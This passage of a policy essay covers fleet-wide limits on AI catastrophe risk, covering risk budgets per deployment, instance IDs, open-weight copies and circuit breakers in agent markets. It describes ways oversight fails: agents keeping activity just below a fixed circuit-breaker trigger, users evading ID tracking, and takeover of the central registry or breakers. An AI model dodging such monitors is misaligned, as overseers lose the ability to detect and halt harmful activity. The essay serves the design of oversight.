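Suppose a regulator allows the invented developer's fleet a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer reserves 0.4 percentage points for common causes, such as a faulty update that reaches every copy, and for cooperation between agents in different deployments. It divides the other 0.6 points among its three deployments.

| Part of the limit | Tasks a year | Share if all tasks count equally | Share the developer chooses | Highest average risk per task |
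|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | 365 million | 0.385 points | 0.20 points | 1 in 183 billion |
| API | 182.5 million | 0.192 points | 0.25 points | 1 in 73 billion |
| Internal agents | 21.9 million | 0.023 points | 0.15 points | 1 in 15 billion |
| Reserve | | 0.400 points | 0.40 points | |
| Total | 569.4 million | 1.000 points | 1.00 points | |

The last column applies to the shares the developer chooses. British aviation regulators divided their limit equally among 100 assumed failure conditions, but giving every task an equal share would suit this developer badly because it would leave almost nothing for the internal agents, which work for over an hour on each task and can reach sensitive systems.

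Adding the shares is safe even if failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. The reserve is for shared causes that teams leave out of their estimates. A team that assesses only the chat product may overlook a cause that also affects the API, or assume that somebody else has counted it. Nobody has the failure records to show that 0.4 points is the right amount, so a cautious developer might start with a larger reserve and release some of it as evidence accumulates.

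Dividing the limit also makes growth visible. If the developer expands from 3,000 internal agents to 30,000, it must cut their average risk per task to 1 in 146 billion or take points from another deployment. Somebody would have to approve that expansion, whereas the developer went from 300 agents to 3,000 without a meeting.

### Splitting, renaming and replacing

A developer can increase its total allowance by splitting up a deployment if each new deployment gets its own allowance. Suppose the regulator allows each deployment 0.25 points of risk, and the developer splits its API into five regional services. The same business is then allowed 1.25 points instead of 0.25. To prevent this, the regulator can fix the total for the fleet and require the developer to take each new deployment's share from an existing deployment.

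Similarly, if each named model has its own 1% limit, a developer can get another 1% by lightly fine-tuning a model and giving the new version a different name. The regulator could treat all versions from one pre-training run as a single model, as the EU's guidelines do, but a successor from a new run would still get its own limit. A developer that retires one model in June and releases the next in July could use up two yearly limits in one calendar year. A limit on the company's total risk, including its affiliates', would cover both models, which is another reason to regulate the developer.

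The reserve also means that, after a failure affecting both the chat product and the API, a developer could count the harm against whichever part of the limit had room left. The regulator should therefore decide in advance which failures count against the reserve.

### Logs and identifiers

To enforce any of these limits, a developer needs a log of exposure for every deployment. The log should record the model version, the number and length of runs, the tools available and which safeguards were on. It has to work independently of the safeguards, because a single setting can disable both, as happened with the filters and logging in Anthropic's contractor chats.

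Counting instances also requires a way to tell them apart. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance an ID, much as every aircraft has a tail number linked to its maintenance history. The ID includes an identifier with two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to the instance. It also contains or links to other information, such as past incidents.

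Chan and colleagues treat an instance as roughly one chat session, but regenerating a response creates a new instance. A user who asks for four versions of one answer therefore creates four instances, although the exposure has hardly grown. A saved conversation keeps its ID when the user reopens it. A fine-tuned system gets a new system identifier linked to the original, and a regulator could use such links to count renamed versions together.

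Linking agents' IDs would also help with counting. In one scenario, a user's agent creates several sub-agents through different companies and has each make scam phone calls. Every sub-agent's ID points back to the original agent, so investigators can connect the calls to one person. Without those links, each company might see only a small, unrelated case.

Chan and colleagues designed IDs mainly to help people decide which systems to trust, investigate incidents and shut down faulty agents. A count based on these IDs would probably be too low. A user can combine two instances in private software to make a third that neither company can detect, or break the link between two chats by copying the old conversation into the new one. An attacker might also use somebody else's ID. More thorough tracking would reduce these gaps but weaken privacy, since the records of a long-running assistant can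 reveal a great deal about its user. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments for now, and would still let systems without IDs use online services.

### Copies that nobody can count

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run copies without telling anybody. Suppose people download a model a million times. If 1% of the downloads lead to ten running copies each, there are 100,000 copies. If 10% lead to 100 each, there are 10 million. The developer cannot tell from its records which figure is closer to the truth.

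Services could count some of these copies by requiring IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring them for large payments and for contacting people. They mention Let's Encrypt, which automated security certificates for websites, as a model for issuing IDs to people who run their own systems, but leave the details to future work. This method would miss a copy that designs a weapon on a private computer, because it would never need an ID.

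A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the protection of reacting to failed attempts, because it can switch off only its own copies. If the copies pose a 0.3% risk of catastrophe each year and people use them for ten years, the total risk is about 3%, whatever the developer learns after the first year.

For open models, a regulator could count the forecast risk from all copies toward the developer's limit before release, set a separate limit, or make large operators responsible for the copies they run. The first option fits a fleet limit best because publication is the last decision the developer fully controls, although it might block a release whose benefits exceed its risks, and the forecast would be very uncertain. Separate thresholds for open models were among the most disputed ideas in Schuett and colleagues' survey. Respondents from the private sector leaned against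 them (−0.42), while others leaned in favour (0.52). Making large operators responsible would miss the many people who run only a few copies.

### Limits where agents meet

Agents from several fleets can also work together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people routinely can, may first emerge from a group of agents that each lack it. In their small-scale example, one agent coordinates a financial report while others find company filings, extract the figures and analyse them. Each agent could stay below a capability threshold that the group exceeds.

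The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, would therefore add safety measures where agents interact. They envision a market where agents trade and delegate tasks, which *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a "sandbox economy". An impermeable sandbox isolates its agents from the outside world, which suits experiments. Tomašev and colleagues consider a permeable sandbox, whose agents can affect the real economy, more practical if people define and monitor every channel in and out.

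Each agent in the market, and any agent it helped create, would have an ID linked to a verified legal owner. Tamper-proof logs would let investigators trace harm through a chain of agents. Automatic circuit breakers would respond to warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of the computing power. They might slow down a few agents at first and, if necessary, pause all non-essential activity. The law could hold a group of agents liable as a single entity, as it does a company, and insurers could charge more for riskier roles.

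A circuit breaker of this kind limits a group of agents based on what they do together, whoever developed them. It might have helped in the Hugging Face attack, which involved agents running different models. But a fixed trigger is easy to avoid. If a breaker stops activity at 10,000 transactions a minute, agents may learn to stay at 9,900. Tomašev and colleagues expect this and recommend triggers that change and stay hidden from the agents. Hiding the triggers conflicts with the most popular statement in Schuett and colleagues' survey, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). The regulator could avoid this conflict by showing the triggers to independent auditors but to no one in the market.

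These measures would not reach agents that operate outside the market. Inside it, there could come to be too many transactions for people to check, and anyone who gained control of the central registry or the circuit breakers could disable them or use them against others. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge both dangers and say that many of their proposed measures still need to be developed.
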